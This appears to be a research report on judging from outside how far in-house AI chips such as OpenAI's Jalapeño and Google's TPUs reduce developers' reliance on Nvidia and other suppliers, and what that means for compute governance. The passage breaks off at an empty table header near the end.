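# Judging from the outside how far in-house AI chips free a developer from its suppliers

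## How AI chips are made and why governments watch who supplies them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training or running AI models. AI developers have mostly bought finished accelerators from Nvidia or, less often, AMD. These are called merchant chips because their makers sell them on the open market. Google began designing its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), more than a decade ago. Amazon and Meta have since started similar efforts, and OpenAI presented its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. These companies design their chips in-house, but other companies still manufacture them.

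Governments have a stake in the change because several of them practise compute governance, which means steering or monitoring AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. They rely on particular companies to carry out the rules. Exporters apply for licences, sellers keep sales records, and factories check who sent them a new design. When a developer changes suppliers, some of these companies are no longer involved and others still are. Working out which requires knowing how an accelerator is made.

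### From architecture to data centre

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a useful example because the company and its partners have disclosed more than usual about who did what. Chip designers first choose the architecture, meaning the arithmetic units, the amount of memory beside them and how data travels between the two. Nvidia and AMD make these choices for a broad market. According to OpenAI (2026), its own engineers made them for Jalapeño, starting from the models and serving systems behind ChatGPT. They designed the chip for inference, which means running trained models to answer users' queries.

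Engineers next turn the architecture into circuits by writing code that describes the logic, then using that code to work out a physical layout of transistors and wires. Merchant firms keep this work in their own hands. AMD, for example, maintains its own production design files and sends its own designs out for manufacture. For an in-house chip, the developer and a design partner share the work, with no clear line between their roles. OpenAI's staff did some of the logic design as well as the architecture. In a later account of the project, OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its AI models shrank the circuit cells in the chip's vector unit by about 13% and those in its matrix unit by about 10%. Broadcom, the design partner, did the silicon implementation, which converts a customer's design into something a factory can make. Google, Meta and Amazon also turn to Broadcom or its rival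 Marvell, whose design services and intellectual property are hard to replicate in-house, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. Both merchant and in-house programmes also rely on suppliers of chip-design software, and OpenAI and AMD both use tools from Synopsys.

Tape-out is the handover of a finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Nvidia and AMD do this for the chips they design. OpenAI and Broadcom say they reached tape-out with Jalapeño in nine months. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years as the norm for a high-performance chip. Jalapeño's foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, which also makes Nvidia's accelerators, so designing its own chip has not changed where the developer's chips are made.

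The accelerator next needs memory. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers the conference where OpenAI presented the details, reports that Jalapeño carries 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Nvidia buys from them directly, while Broadcom buys the HBM for custom chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told Reuters that SK Hynix and Samsung supply the company and that the heavy memory requirement reduces its margins. OpenAI therefore depends on the memory makers indirectly, through Broadcom's contracts. For both Nvidia's chips and custom chips, the foundry or a specialist assembly firm joins the memory and processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. OpenAI did not name the packager when it announced Jalapeño.

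Packaged chips then go into servers. The Canadian manufacturer Celestica builds the boards and racks for Jalapeño. Each rack holds 128 accelerators, and a group of sixteen racks holds 2,048, connected by Broadcom's network switches. Nvidia's customers can order complete systems that contract manufacturers assemble with Nvidia's own networking inside. For the last stage, software, Nvidia supplies its customers with CUDA, a programming platform that much AI code depends on, whereas OpenAI writes its own kernels (the small programs that carry out the core arithmetic on a chip) and its own scheduling system.

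With its in-house chip, OpenAI has taken over the architecture, some of the logic design and the software from Nvidia. Broadcom does most of the rest of Nvidia's job, and TSMC and the memory makers do the same work as before. OpenAI also still relies heavily on Nvidia's chips for training, as HotHardware notes.

Developers that leave Nvidia may all end up depending on Broadcom instead. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* lists Google, OpenAI and Meta among Broadcom's partners for custom chips, and adds that Anthropic has signed equipment leases with it worth $161 billion over five years. A government that wants few companies to watch might not mind this, but developers would gain less independence than they wanted.

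### Why chips attract regulators

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though they credit Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018. They compare the inputs to AI development to see which ones a government could control. Data and algorithms are intangible, and nobody can recall them once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Computing hardware differs from data and algorithms in four ways.

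Computing power is detectable because a large training run takes thousands of chips, a big building and a great deal of electricity. The paper's example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking or cooling. OpenAI now plans for Jalapeño at the scale of gigawatts. Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. It is also measurable, since an inspector can count chips and read their performance off a specification sheet.

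The paper does not discuss how in-house chips complicate that third property. A company that sells chips has to publish specifications to sell them, but a developer that makes chips only for itself has no customers to inform. Outsiders know Jalapeño's memory and power draw because OpenAI chose to present them.

The last property is the concentration of supply, where in-house chips bear most directly on the case for compute governance. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the design of data-centre graphics chips, the main type of accelerator, at over 90%. They put TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips (10 nanometres and below) at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on. In-house design reduces Nvidia's share, and the figure given here is already several years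 old. Analysts at Omdia, cited by The Daily Upside, expect custom chips to outsell graphics chips by volume as soon as 2028. In-house design does not reduce the dominance of TSMC or ASML. The case for compute governance rests at least as much on those two companies as on Nvidia, so in-house chips would slowly weaken only part of it.

The paper uses the four properties to derive three things a government could do: see who is building what, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules by withholding it. It acknowledges weak points. Finding a data centre does not reveal which model runs inside it, a determined builder could hide one underground, and better algorithms reduce the hardware that a given capability needs. Export controls may also push their targets to build their own supply chain. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an international halt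 to dangerous AI development that would rely on controlling specialised chips, but they still list the viability of compute governance among their open research questions, which seems the right degree of confidence.

### Which levers depend on the seller

Governments use or propose about half a dozen policy tools along the chip supply chain. Each applies to a particular company, so a developer's move from merchant chips to its own affects each tool differently.

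| Lever | Company where it takes hold | Effect of a move to in-house chips |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Whoever ships the chip abroad | Remains, with a different applicant |
| Location or security features | Chip designer and seller | Weakens where it rests on the seller's terms of sale |
| Sales records | Seller of finished chips | Weakens most |
| Foundry and packager checks | TSMC, Samsung, packaging firms | Remains |
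| Limits on chipmaking equipment | ASML and other toolmakers | Remains |
| Cloud providers' customer checks | Data-centre operator | Depends on who runs the data centre |

Export licensing still applies to chips that a developer designs itself, because US rules sort chips by technical class, regardless of brand. Under the American rule of November 2026, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. That test would apply to an OpenAI chip in the controlled class just as it does to an Nvidia chip. But the licences cover exports, so they matter little to an American developer that installs its own chips in the United States, whoever designed them.

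The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would have the government require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence package, but it was not yet law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the options in the draft are facility inspections, company attestations, or a signal from the chip that reveals its location. The industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

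Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence than a sponsor's recollection. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the company has announced it will require neoclouds outside the United States (firms whose main business is renting out AI computing) to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. A company that sells chips to others can thus extend tracking to many customers through its terms of sale. This doesn't work when a developer designs its own chips, because the developer would be setting terms for itself. A legal duty would hold up better, since the bill as introduced, in the text on GovInfo, defines the chips it covers by export class, and an in-house accelerator could fall within it. Tracking matters less for Jalapeño servers, however, because it exists to catch smuggling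 and these servers go only to OpenAI, with no resale market from which chips could leak. Even if a chip were diverted, tracking would only show where it is, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out, and would not stop it from working.

Sales records are the evidence most weakened when a developer designs its own chips. When a developer buys from Nvidia, Nvidia has a record of the buyer and the number of chips. Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry of AI chips, but a registry that relied only on sellers' reports would miss accelerators that are never sold. The nearest substitutes are Broadcom's invoices to the developer, TSMC's output records and the memory makers' delivery records. These companies serve several developers at once, however, and a delivery of memory to Broadcom does not by itself show whose chip it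 will go into. An in-house chip can also be sold to another developer, which would create a sales record. *OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips as part of its AI build-out* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes such a plan, citing a person familiar with it.

Foundry checks remain effective when developers design their own chips, and may become more important. US rules already require foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced chip belongs to the controlled class if its designer lacks official approval, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the November rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Every new in-house programme is subject to these checks, since there is almost nowhere else to have such a chip made. However, a design partner often arranges production. If Broadcom places the order, the foundry's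 paperwork starts with Broadcom, and a regulator who wants to know about the developer has to trace the order one company further. Limits on chipmaking equipment apply earlier in the supply chain and do not depend on who designed the chip.

Customer checks by cloud providers depend on whether the developer and the data centre operator are separate companies, not on who designed the chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies which rent out computing power can keep records of their customers, verify in broad terms what they do and cut off those who break rules. Billing and usage data would probably let a provider tell a training run from inference and estimate its size. A developer with its own chips may well still rent the building or the whole service, but if one company is both developer and operator, the outside check becomes self-reporting.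 The paper therefore proposes that the same duties cover internal providers, so that no AI company can avoid them by classing its usage as internal.

How much this matters for a given developer depends on how much of its computing runs on its own chips, but developers seldom say how many they have. OpenAI announced Jalapeño in gigawatts of planned capacity. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data centre for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relays a report, which Reuters could not verify, of talks about some 300 megawatts of the chips in one leased data centre. Both figures are for power, which limits the number of chips but doesn't reveal it. Outsiders can more easily find out who works on a chip programme, roughly what it costs and what it has delivered before. An assessor then has to judge how far this evidence can substitute for a chip count, and which suppliers each kind of evidence is informative about.

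## Measuring how far a developer relies on outside suppliers

If a developer did publish its chip counts, the natural figure to work out from them would be its in-house share, the fraction of its computing power that comes from chips it designed:

In-house share = Σ (in-house chips × performance per chip) ÷ Σ (all chips × performance per chip)

Each sum covers every chip model the developer uses, including rented chips. The formula weights chips by performance because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. In its estimates of the world's AI hardware, the research organisation Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, according to its *FAQ*. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

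A hypothetical developer has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, of which 300,000 come from its own chips. Its in-house share is 30% and its reliance on merchant chips is 70%. Raw chip counts could give a very different impression. If each in-house chip had half the power of an H100 and each merchant chip had two and a half times as much, the developer would own 600,000 chips of its own design and 280,000 merchant chips, and could truthfully announce that it had designed about two thirds of its chips.

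The 70% figure covers only reliance on the sellers of finished chips. If TSMC makes both the in-house chips and the merchant ones, the developer still relies on that foundry for 100% of its computing power, as it did before the programme began. The same calculation works for most suppliers. It divides the computing power of the chips that need the supplier by the developer's total computing power. The results don't add up to 100%, because every chip depends on several companies.

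### Reliance layer by layer

The table applies this to the invented developer before and after it had its own chip, assuming that one foundry makes everything and that a design partner worked on every in-house chip.

| Supplier layer | What to add up | Before | With a 30% in-house share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of finished chips | Computing power of merchant chips | 100% | 70% |
| Design partner | Computing power of in-house chips the partner worked on | 0% | 30% |
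| Foundry | Computing power of chips from the main foundry | 100% | 100% |
| Memory makers | Gigabytes of HBM from outside makers | 100% | 100% |
| Advanced packaging | Computing power of chips that outside firms package | 100% | 100% |
| Chip-design software | Computing power of chips designed with outside firms' tools | 100% | 100% |
| Server builders | Computing power in servers that outside firms assemble | 100% | 100% |
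| Data-centre owners | Computing power the developer rents | Any value | No necessary change |

Only reliance on the seller falls. Reliance on a design partner rises from zero to 30%, so the programme has added a company that could delay the developer. Memory has to be measured in its own unit because accelerators differ in how much HBM they carry per unit of computing power. An in-house chip with unusually large memory could increase the amount the developer needs from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

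Some of the dependencies listed at 100% are riskier than others. A developer that lost one of the three HBM makers could try the other two, probably at a worse price. A developer that lost TSMC would have to turn to Samsung and redo a good deal of physical design work. An assessor should therefore record, next to each percentage, the next-best supplier and how long a switch would take.

The layers also limit one another. *Владычеству Nvidia на рынке чипов грозит крах* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews, notes that Nvidia reserves a large part of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in advance, as well as HBM supplies. A developer that wants to replace Nvidia's chips with its own must therefore compete with Nvidia for the packaging and memory to build them. Even Google seems to face a similar constraint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* quotes an industry analyst who believes Google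 has to install large numbers of Nvidia chips because it can't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres.

### The fleet, new purchases and the work the chips do

The in-house share of a developer's installed chips can differ a lot from the in-house share of its current purchases. Suppose the invented developer adds 400,000 H100-equivalents next year, and 240,000 of them are its own. Its in-house share of purchases is 60%, but its in-house share of installed chips rises only from 30% to 39%. The installed share is the right measure for judging what the developer can train today. The purchase share matters more to a regulator worried about losing sight of future sales, because the developer's orders from Nvidia will fall well before its installed chips are retired.

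Fast growth closes the gap between the mix of chips a developer buys and the mix in its whole fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, so more than three quarters of the 2025 capacity was added within the year. At that pace, nearly all of a developer's fleet comes from about the last two years of purchases, and an in-house share based on last year's data is nearly useless.

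The in-house share should be calculated separately for training and inference, because some in-house chips do only one of them. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and the other half to serving users. If a developer with an overall in-house share of 30% divided its fleet the same way and used its own chips only for inference, they would supply 60% of its computing for inference and none for training.

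Developers also differ in how much of their computing goes to serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. An inference chip would therefore have less work to take over at Anthropic than at OpenAI, though it could also handle some of Anthropic's internal use of its models.

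Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents ignore differences in memory and software, and that they are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Inference is often limited by memory instead, so H100-equivalents are least reliable for inference chips like Jalapeño.

An assessor should count rented chips as well as owned ones. Epoch's ownership data list a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If an assessor counted only owned chips, OpenAI could buy a first batch of Jalapeño servers and appear to have an in-house share close to 100%, while still renting far more Nvidia capacity from Microsoft and Oracle.

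### The best available estimates

Google has the largest in-house fleet, and outsiders have better numbers for it than for any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, with a confidence interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts the in-house share at around three quarters, with Nvidia chips making up the remaining quarter or so. These figures are for the end of 2025.

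Epoch estimates how many chips Google has without a chip count from Google. For TPUs, it starts with the revenue of Broadcom, Google's design partner, and analysts' estimates of prices and volumes. It counts every TPU made before 2026 as Google's, because Google had rented TPUs out but not sold them.

The Nvidia part takes more guesswork, because Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue but doesn't break this down by company. Epoch divides it up with help from analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia, checks the result against each company's spending on capital equipment, and estimates about 8% for Google through 2024 and 9% in 2025. It then converts revenue into chips and adds 3% to 6% to the count because big buyers get discounts. To express its uncertainty, Epoch runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible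 ranges, and reports the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

Google's in-house share is less uncertain than its number of TPUs. If the Nvidia figure is held at 1.25 million H100-equivalents, the share is 71% at the low end of the TPU interval and 78% at the high end. Uncertainty about the Nvidia figure would widen that range. Epoch acknowledges that Google might have cut its Nvidia purchases in 2025 by more than the estimate allows. Google's capital spending doesn't help settle this, because so much of it goes on TPU data centres. In-house chips therefore make a company's spending harder to interpret.

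Sales figures also overstate how many chips are in operation, because vendors book revenue when they deliver hardware to an immediate customer, often a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run. Epoch AI allows one quarter for this delay, which reduces a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to about 16 million in operation.

None of these figures is the in-house share of Google DeepMind, which develops the company's main AI models. Google also rents chips to cloud customers and uses them for search and advertising. An Epoch researcher's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's computing power. The TPU fleet could supply all of that, so DeepMind might not use Nvidia chips at all. If it instead used every Nvidia chip Google owns, its in-house share would be about half. The company-wide figure can't narrow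 that range. Google also has a reason to own Nvidia chips beyond its own needs, because many cloud customers prefer them.

Shipment data also allow a rough estimate for new purchases. An infographic on Voronoi puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 976,000 for Google. If Google bought 9% of Nvidia's shipments, about 79% of its new computing power that quarter was in-house. That is close to the in-house share of its existing fleet, so its reliance on Nvidia was probably fairly steady. Epoch thinks Google's share of Nvidia's shipments in 2025 is unlikely to have been as low as 5% or as high as 15%, which would put the in-house share at 87% or 69%.

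Amazon's position was changing faster. Epoch gives it the same 9% of Nvidia's sales, which implies that about 45% of its new computing power came from its own chips, or 33% and 60% at the same limits. Nvidia still supplied most of the computing power Amazon had acquired up to then. The calculation is crude because it applies a yearly share to a single quarter, but the difference between the in-house share of new computing power and the in-house share of the total is large enough to matter.

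Much less data is available for other companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), which catalogued the world's large AI clusters, found no trustworthy totals for the chips that Microsoft, Amazon and Meta design themselves. Epoch has since produced estimates for Amazon, but it still leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's chips on the grounds that both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon. Epoch mentions that Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA accelerators, but that count can't be used in the formula without the performance per chip. Meta's in-house share is therefore zero on Epoch's chart, although the true value is small and unknown.

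### Leverage, substitution and survival

A developer may want its own chip so that it can get better terms from Nvidia, replace some of Nvidia's chips, or keep operating if Nvidia stops selling to it. These aims require very different amounts of hardware, so the same share of in-house chips can be enough for one aim but too small for another.

A developer may get better terms from a supplier without installing any chips of its own, as long as the supplier believes the developer has an alternative. Reuters reported in 2025, more than a year before OpenAI had a chip to show, that people at the company saw its planned chip partly as leverage in negotiations with other suppliers. If leverage was the main aim, a small production run would not mean that the project had failed or that OpenAI had become independent of its suppliers.

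Anthropic's case suggests that a developer can gain leverage over suppliers without designing its own chips. Its IPO prospectus lists Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips, and describes them as a single pool of computing. Other companies designed all of them, so Anthropic's in-house share under the formula is zero. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead, whom CNews quotes from a Business Insider article, argues that a customer able to move work between four platforms negotiates very differently from one that can't, and that Nvidia's pricing power could suffer. Ashish Nadkarni of the research firm IDC adds that the mix protects Anthropic from swings in Nvidia's supply. Both points are plausible, but neither analyst offers evidence of lower prices.

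AMD made the clearest concession on record. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, OpenAI holds warrants for up to 10% of AMD's stock as part of its agreement to buy AMD chips. But AMD was trying to break into a market that Nvidia dominates, and might have offered as much to a buyer with no chip programme of its own.

A developer also has leverage only over contracts that are still open to negotiation. Tom's Hardware, citing the filing, reports that Anthropic can't end its main TPU agreements unless the other side defaults or commits a serious breach. Being able to move a model to another chip helps little if the developer must still pay for the first one.

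The in-house share directly measures partial substitution. Google is the most advanced case, and it still buys Nvidia chips in large numbers. If a developer's in-house share is 30%, Nvidia's sales records still cover 70% of its fleet, so a government that relies on those records loses some information but keeps most of it.

Carrying on after a cut-off is much harder, and how hard depends on which supplier stops selling. Suppose the hypothetical developer had planned to double its fleet next year with the same mix of chips. If Nvidia stopped selling to it, the fleet would grow by 30% instead of 100%, unless the developer could get more packaging and memory at short notice. If TSMC stopped, the fleet would not grow at all. Either cut-off would slow the developer long before stopping it, because the million H100-equivalents already installed would keep running until they wore out.

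An in-house chip that only runs inference also offers some protection for training. The hypothetical developer uses 500,000 merchant H100-equivalents for training and another 200,000 for inference. If the merchant seller cut it off, the developer could use new in-house chips for inference and move the merchant chips they replace to training. Training capacity could grow by 40% before there were no more merchant chips to move. A zero in-house share for training therefore makes the developer look slightly more exposed than it is.

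Developers that rent chips face a more immediate risk than those that buy them, because the chips' owner can end the lease, while Nvidia can't easily take back a chip it has sold. Anthropic rents Nvidia capacity from SpaceXAI under a deal worth up to $120.5 billion, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Neither the in-house share nor the foundry row would show this risk.

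### Software as a switching cost

Developers can't always shift work between chips this way, because a model often can't run, or can't run well, on whichever chip is free. They have written much of their low-level code for Nvidia's CUDA platform and have to convert or rewrite it for other chips, where it may run slowly at first. If the invented developer's models achieved only 70% of the performance on its own chips that the specifications imply relative to Nvidia's, its 300,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 210,000, and its in-house share would in effect be 23%.

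The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft dropped AMD after one generation of chips, the MI300X, because the memory was unreliable and the software poor. Microsoft skipped the next two chips in the line and has only now announced that it will return. AMD had chips to sell throughout, so a measure based only on hardware would have counted AMD as an available alternative to Nvidia.

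AI models that write code may be making it easier to switch chips. In a video for investors on 10 November 2026, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. He said such work used to take dozens of engineers months. By Anthropic's account, the model converted or wrote nearly all the kernels. If a developer can do this whenever it likes, CUDA ties it to Nvidia much less than most analysts have assumed.

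Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* compares the versions of the claim and finds that a footnote limits the three-day figure to prompt processing for one Anthropic model on AMD's MI355X. Prompt processing is the step in which a model reads its input, before it starts to write a reply. Anthropic hasn't said whether the work also covered writing replies, and the footnote doesn't mention training. The footnote describes the result as "a useful level of performance" without defining useful, and Anthropic has published no speed comparison with Nvidia's chips. Anthropic estimated the baseline of six to 12 months from its past experience with new chips rather than by running the two methods side by side. The prospectus gives no number.

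No outsider has checked the result either. Tom's Hardware gives the claim more weight than AMD's own statements because Anthropic buys chips and doesn't sell them. That reasoning is partly fair, but the claim benefited both Anthropic, which was selling shares at the time, and AMD, one of the companies that had agreed to buy them.

Other, less dramatic evidence supports the same conclusion. In August 2025, AMD's researchers published a coding agent that produced correct versions of 19 of 30 expert-written kernels. Its kernels ran at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' on average. Philippe Tillet of OpenAI said at an AMD event in July 2026 that a single engineer had needed only a few days to confirm that everything worked on AMD's new racks, though that is a lower bar than matching Nvidia's speed. Still, the progress over a year looks real, and it will probably help with inference code first.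 Moorhead, who sees Anthropic's flexibility as a threat to Nvidia, says that moving work between chips remains difficult, especially for training.

Nvidia could still stay ahead for two reasons. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company also uses AI to write kernels and knows its own hardware best, so better coding models may speed up Nvidia's chips along with everyone else's. Coding agents also need chips to test their code on, and SemiAnalysis found that AMD's own developers were short of chips. This problem would be worse for an in-house programme, which can test only in simulation until its first chips come back from the foundry.

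Easier porting helps in-house chip programmes but also weakens the case for them. A new chip has no existing software, so automated kernel writing removes one of the main reasons such projects disappoint. But it also makes AMD's chips and Google's TPUs easier to adopt, and a developer that can switch freely among four sellers has less need to design its own chip.

An outsider can assess software reliance by recording which of a developer's models run daily on more than one company's chips, for what kind of work and at what speed. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, but doesn't say how the work is divided. This is still better evidence of portability than a three-day demonstration. If the AMD result holds up elsewhere, a small team of kernel engineers will no longer be much evidence that a developer is dependent on one seller.

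## What the size of a chip team shows

Outsiders can often learn how many people work on a chip programme long before they learn how many chips it has produced. But a developer can pay a design partner to do much of the work, so two developers with the same plans may employ very different numbers of engineers. Headcount mainly measures how much work a developer keeps in-house, and is only a rough guide to its ambitions.

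### The jobs in a chip team

| Job | What the engineers do | Can a design partner take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choose the arithmetic units, memory and data paths | Rarely, since this is the reason for having one's own chip |
| Logic design | Write the code that describes the circuits | In part, often by supplying ready-made blocks |
| Verification | Check before manufacture that the code does what the architects intended | In part |
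| Physical design | Turn the code into a layout and check its timing, power and heat | Yes, this is a partner's usual job |
| Packaging and testing | Plan how the chip joins its memory and how the factory tests it | Yes |
| Compilers and kernels | Write the software that runs AI models on the chip | Hardly, because it takes close knowledge of the models |

Logic designers write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between a chip's storage cells on each clock tick. Verification often needs more people than logic design, because nobody can patch a manufactured chip the way programmers patch software. If a first tape-out fails, the developer must find the fault, correct the design and wait for the foundry again. That wait is typically about six months, according to *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, a Reuters report published in The Edge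 Malaysia in February 2025.

Suppose two developers build the same chip. One employs 300 engineers: 25 in architecture, 60 in logic design, 90 in verification, 60 in physical design, 15 in packaging and testing, and 50 in software. The other hands physical design, packaging and testing, and half the verification to a partner, so it needs only 180. Its team is 120 people smaller because it relies on the partner, even though it wants an equally good chip.

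The missing jobs are thus more informative than the total. A developer without physical-design engineers can't reach tape-out alone, however many architects it hires.

### How OpenAI's team grew

OpenAI is the best test case because outsiders have several figures for the size of its team and can compare them with a working chip. Seipel (2024), in *OpenAI is creating its own in-house chip with Broadcom and TSMC*, cites Reuters as saying that the team had roughly 20 chip engineers in October 2024, some of whom had worked on Google's TPUs. Reuters reported that the team had doubled to 40 by February 2025. Its leader, Richard Ho, had helped run the TPU programme. Reuters said the team was smaller than the large efforts at Google and Amazon, and that OpenAI would have to hire hundreds of engineers to match the scope of their programmes.

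OpenAI's team for this chip kept growing but never reached the hundreds. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) gives an average of fewer than 100 people during development, and Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* gives the same figure. The articles are probably not independent confirmation, since both draw heavily on OpenAI's own account.

A team that averaged under 100 people could also have been larger than that by the end. If a 20-month project averaged 90 people overall but 30 over the first five months, it must have averaged 110 over the other fifteen. With an overall average of 60 and the same start, the later average would be 70. Neither article gives the peak or makes clear whether the count includes the people who wrote the chip's software.

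The team could stay small partly because Broadcom handled the physical design. None of the published figures for OpenAI's team appears to include Broadcom's engineers.

OpenAI had a chip team of 40 people and still built a serious chip, so a small team doesn't show that a developer can't build one. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) describes the chip as reticle-sized, or about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, reports that first-generation chips generally aren't competitive, but that on several open models this one beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip the analysts had been able to test. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the analysts watched some of the runs in its lab but did not run their full set of tests. They say Nvidia's newer Rubin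 chips would be a fairer comparison than the Blackwell chips in the charts.

Reuters was still right that a programme on the scale of Google's would need hundreds of engineers, but OpenAI has built one chip for one kind of work.

### Which nine months?

OpenAI's claim that it designed the chip in nine months makes the team look extraordinarily productive, so it matters when the nine months began. The June 2026 announcement described the period in one place as "from design to production" and in another as from initial design to tape-out. The starting point was more precise when OpenAI presented the chip at the Hot Chips conference in August. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes roughly nine months from initial RTL to tape-out, which excludes the architecture work done before anyone wrote circuit code.

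Some published accounts give longer periods. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out and put the start of design work in mid-2024. Infobae reports less than 20 months from the initial architecture to the first chip. These figures and the foundry's usual six months suggest a rough timeline.

| Event | Approximate date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring and design work | Mid-2024 | Shan and colleagues |
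| First RTL | January or February 2025 | Nine months before tape-out |
| Tape-out | October or November 2025 | Sixteen months after mid-2024, and about six months before the first chips |
| First chips back from the foundry | May 2026 | Infobae |
| Public announcement | June 2026 | OpenAI |

In February 2025, Reuters reported that its sources expected OpenAI to finish the design within the next few months, but by this calendar the engineers had only just begun to write RTL. One explanation for the mismatch is that OpenAI dropped an earlier design and started again.

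Some evidence suggests that the planned chip Reuters described was not Jalapeño. Reuters called it training-focused, whereas Jalapeño is for inference. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Ho said that his team had started from scratch, with no existing code. But Reuters also said the chip would at first mainly run models, so its description of the chip's purpose was muddled. The other details match Jalapeño: Ho's team, Broadcom as partner, TSMC as foundry, high-bandwidth memory and a target of mass production in 2026. Reuters also reported a plan to send the design to TSMC by the end of 2025, and a tape-out that autumn would have met that deadline.

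None of these accounts mentions an abandoned design. More likely, OpenAI had a single project that ran some months later than the sources had hoped and narrowed its aim to inference. Reuters' sources may also have meant the architecture when they spoke of finalising the design. If OpenAI did drop a chip, its team was less productive than Jalapeño alone suggests, because part of the work went into a chip it never made.

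In the Tom's Hardware interview, Ho says "that work" started in November 2025, but nine months from then would be August 2026, two months after OpenAI announced that it had working samples. He may have misspoken, or meant some particular use of the AI tools. Infobae's account supports an earlier start, since it says the engineers began with models such as o3, which predates the August 2025 release of GPT-5.

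The time saved depends on where the count starts. Ho gives 18 months to two years as the old norm. Nine months would cut that by at least half. But if the norm includes architecture work, the right comparison is with Shan and colleagues' 16 months, and the saving is between a tenth and a third. Design work also continued after tape-out. Tom's Hardware reports that a revised version of the chip delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first.

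### Anthropic and the older programmes

Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson confirmed the plan in August 2026 and that Anthropic was looking for processor designers and verification experts. The reported figure of 15 people in November 2026 is unconfirmed.

If the figure is right, Anthropic's team is slightly smaller than OpenAI's was in October 2024. OpenAI took about 13 months from then to reach tape-out and 19 to get its first chips. At the same pace, Anthropic would reach tape-out around the end of 2027 and get its first chips in mid-2028. Better AI tools or a partner that took on more of the work could shorten this. But OpenAI had already recruited engineers who knew Google's TPUs, and a team without that experience could take longer.

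| Programme | Date | Reported size | Source | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
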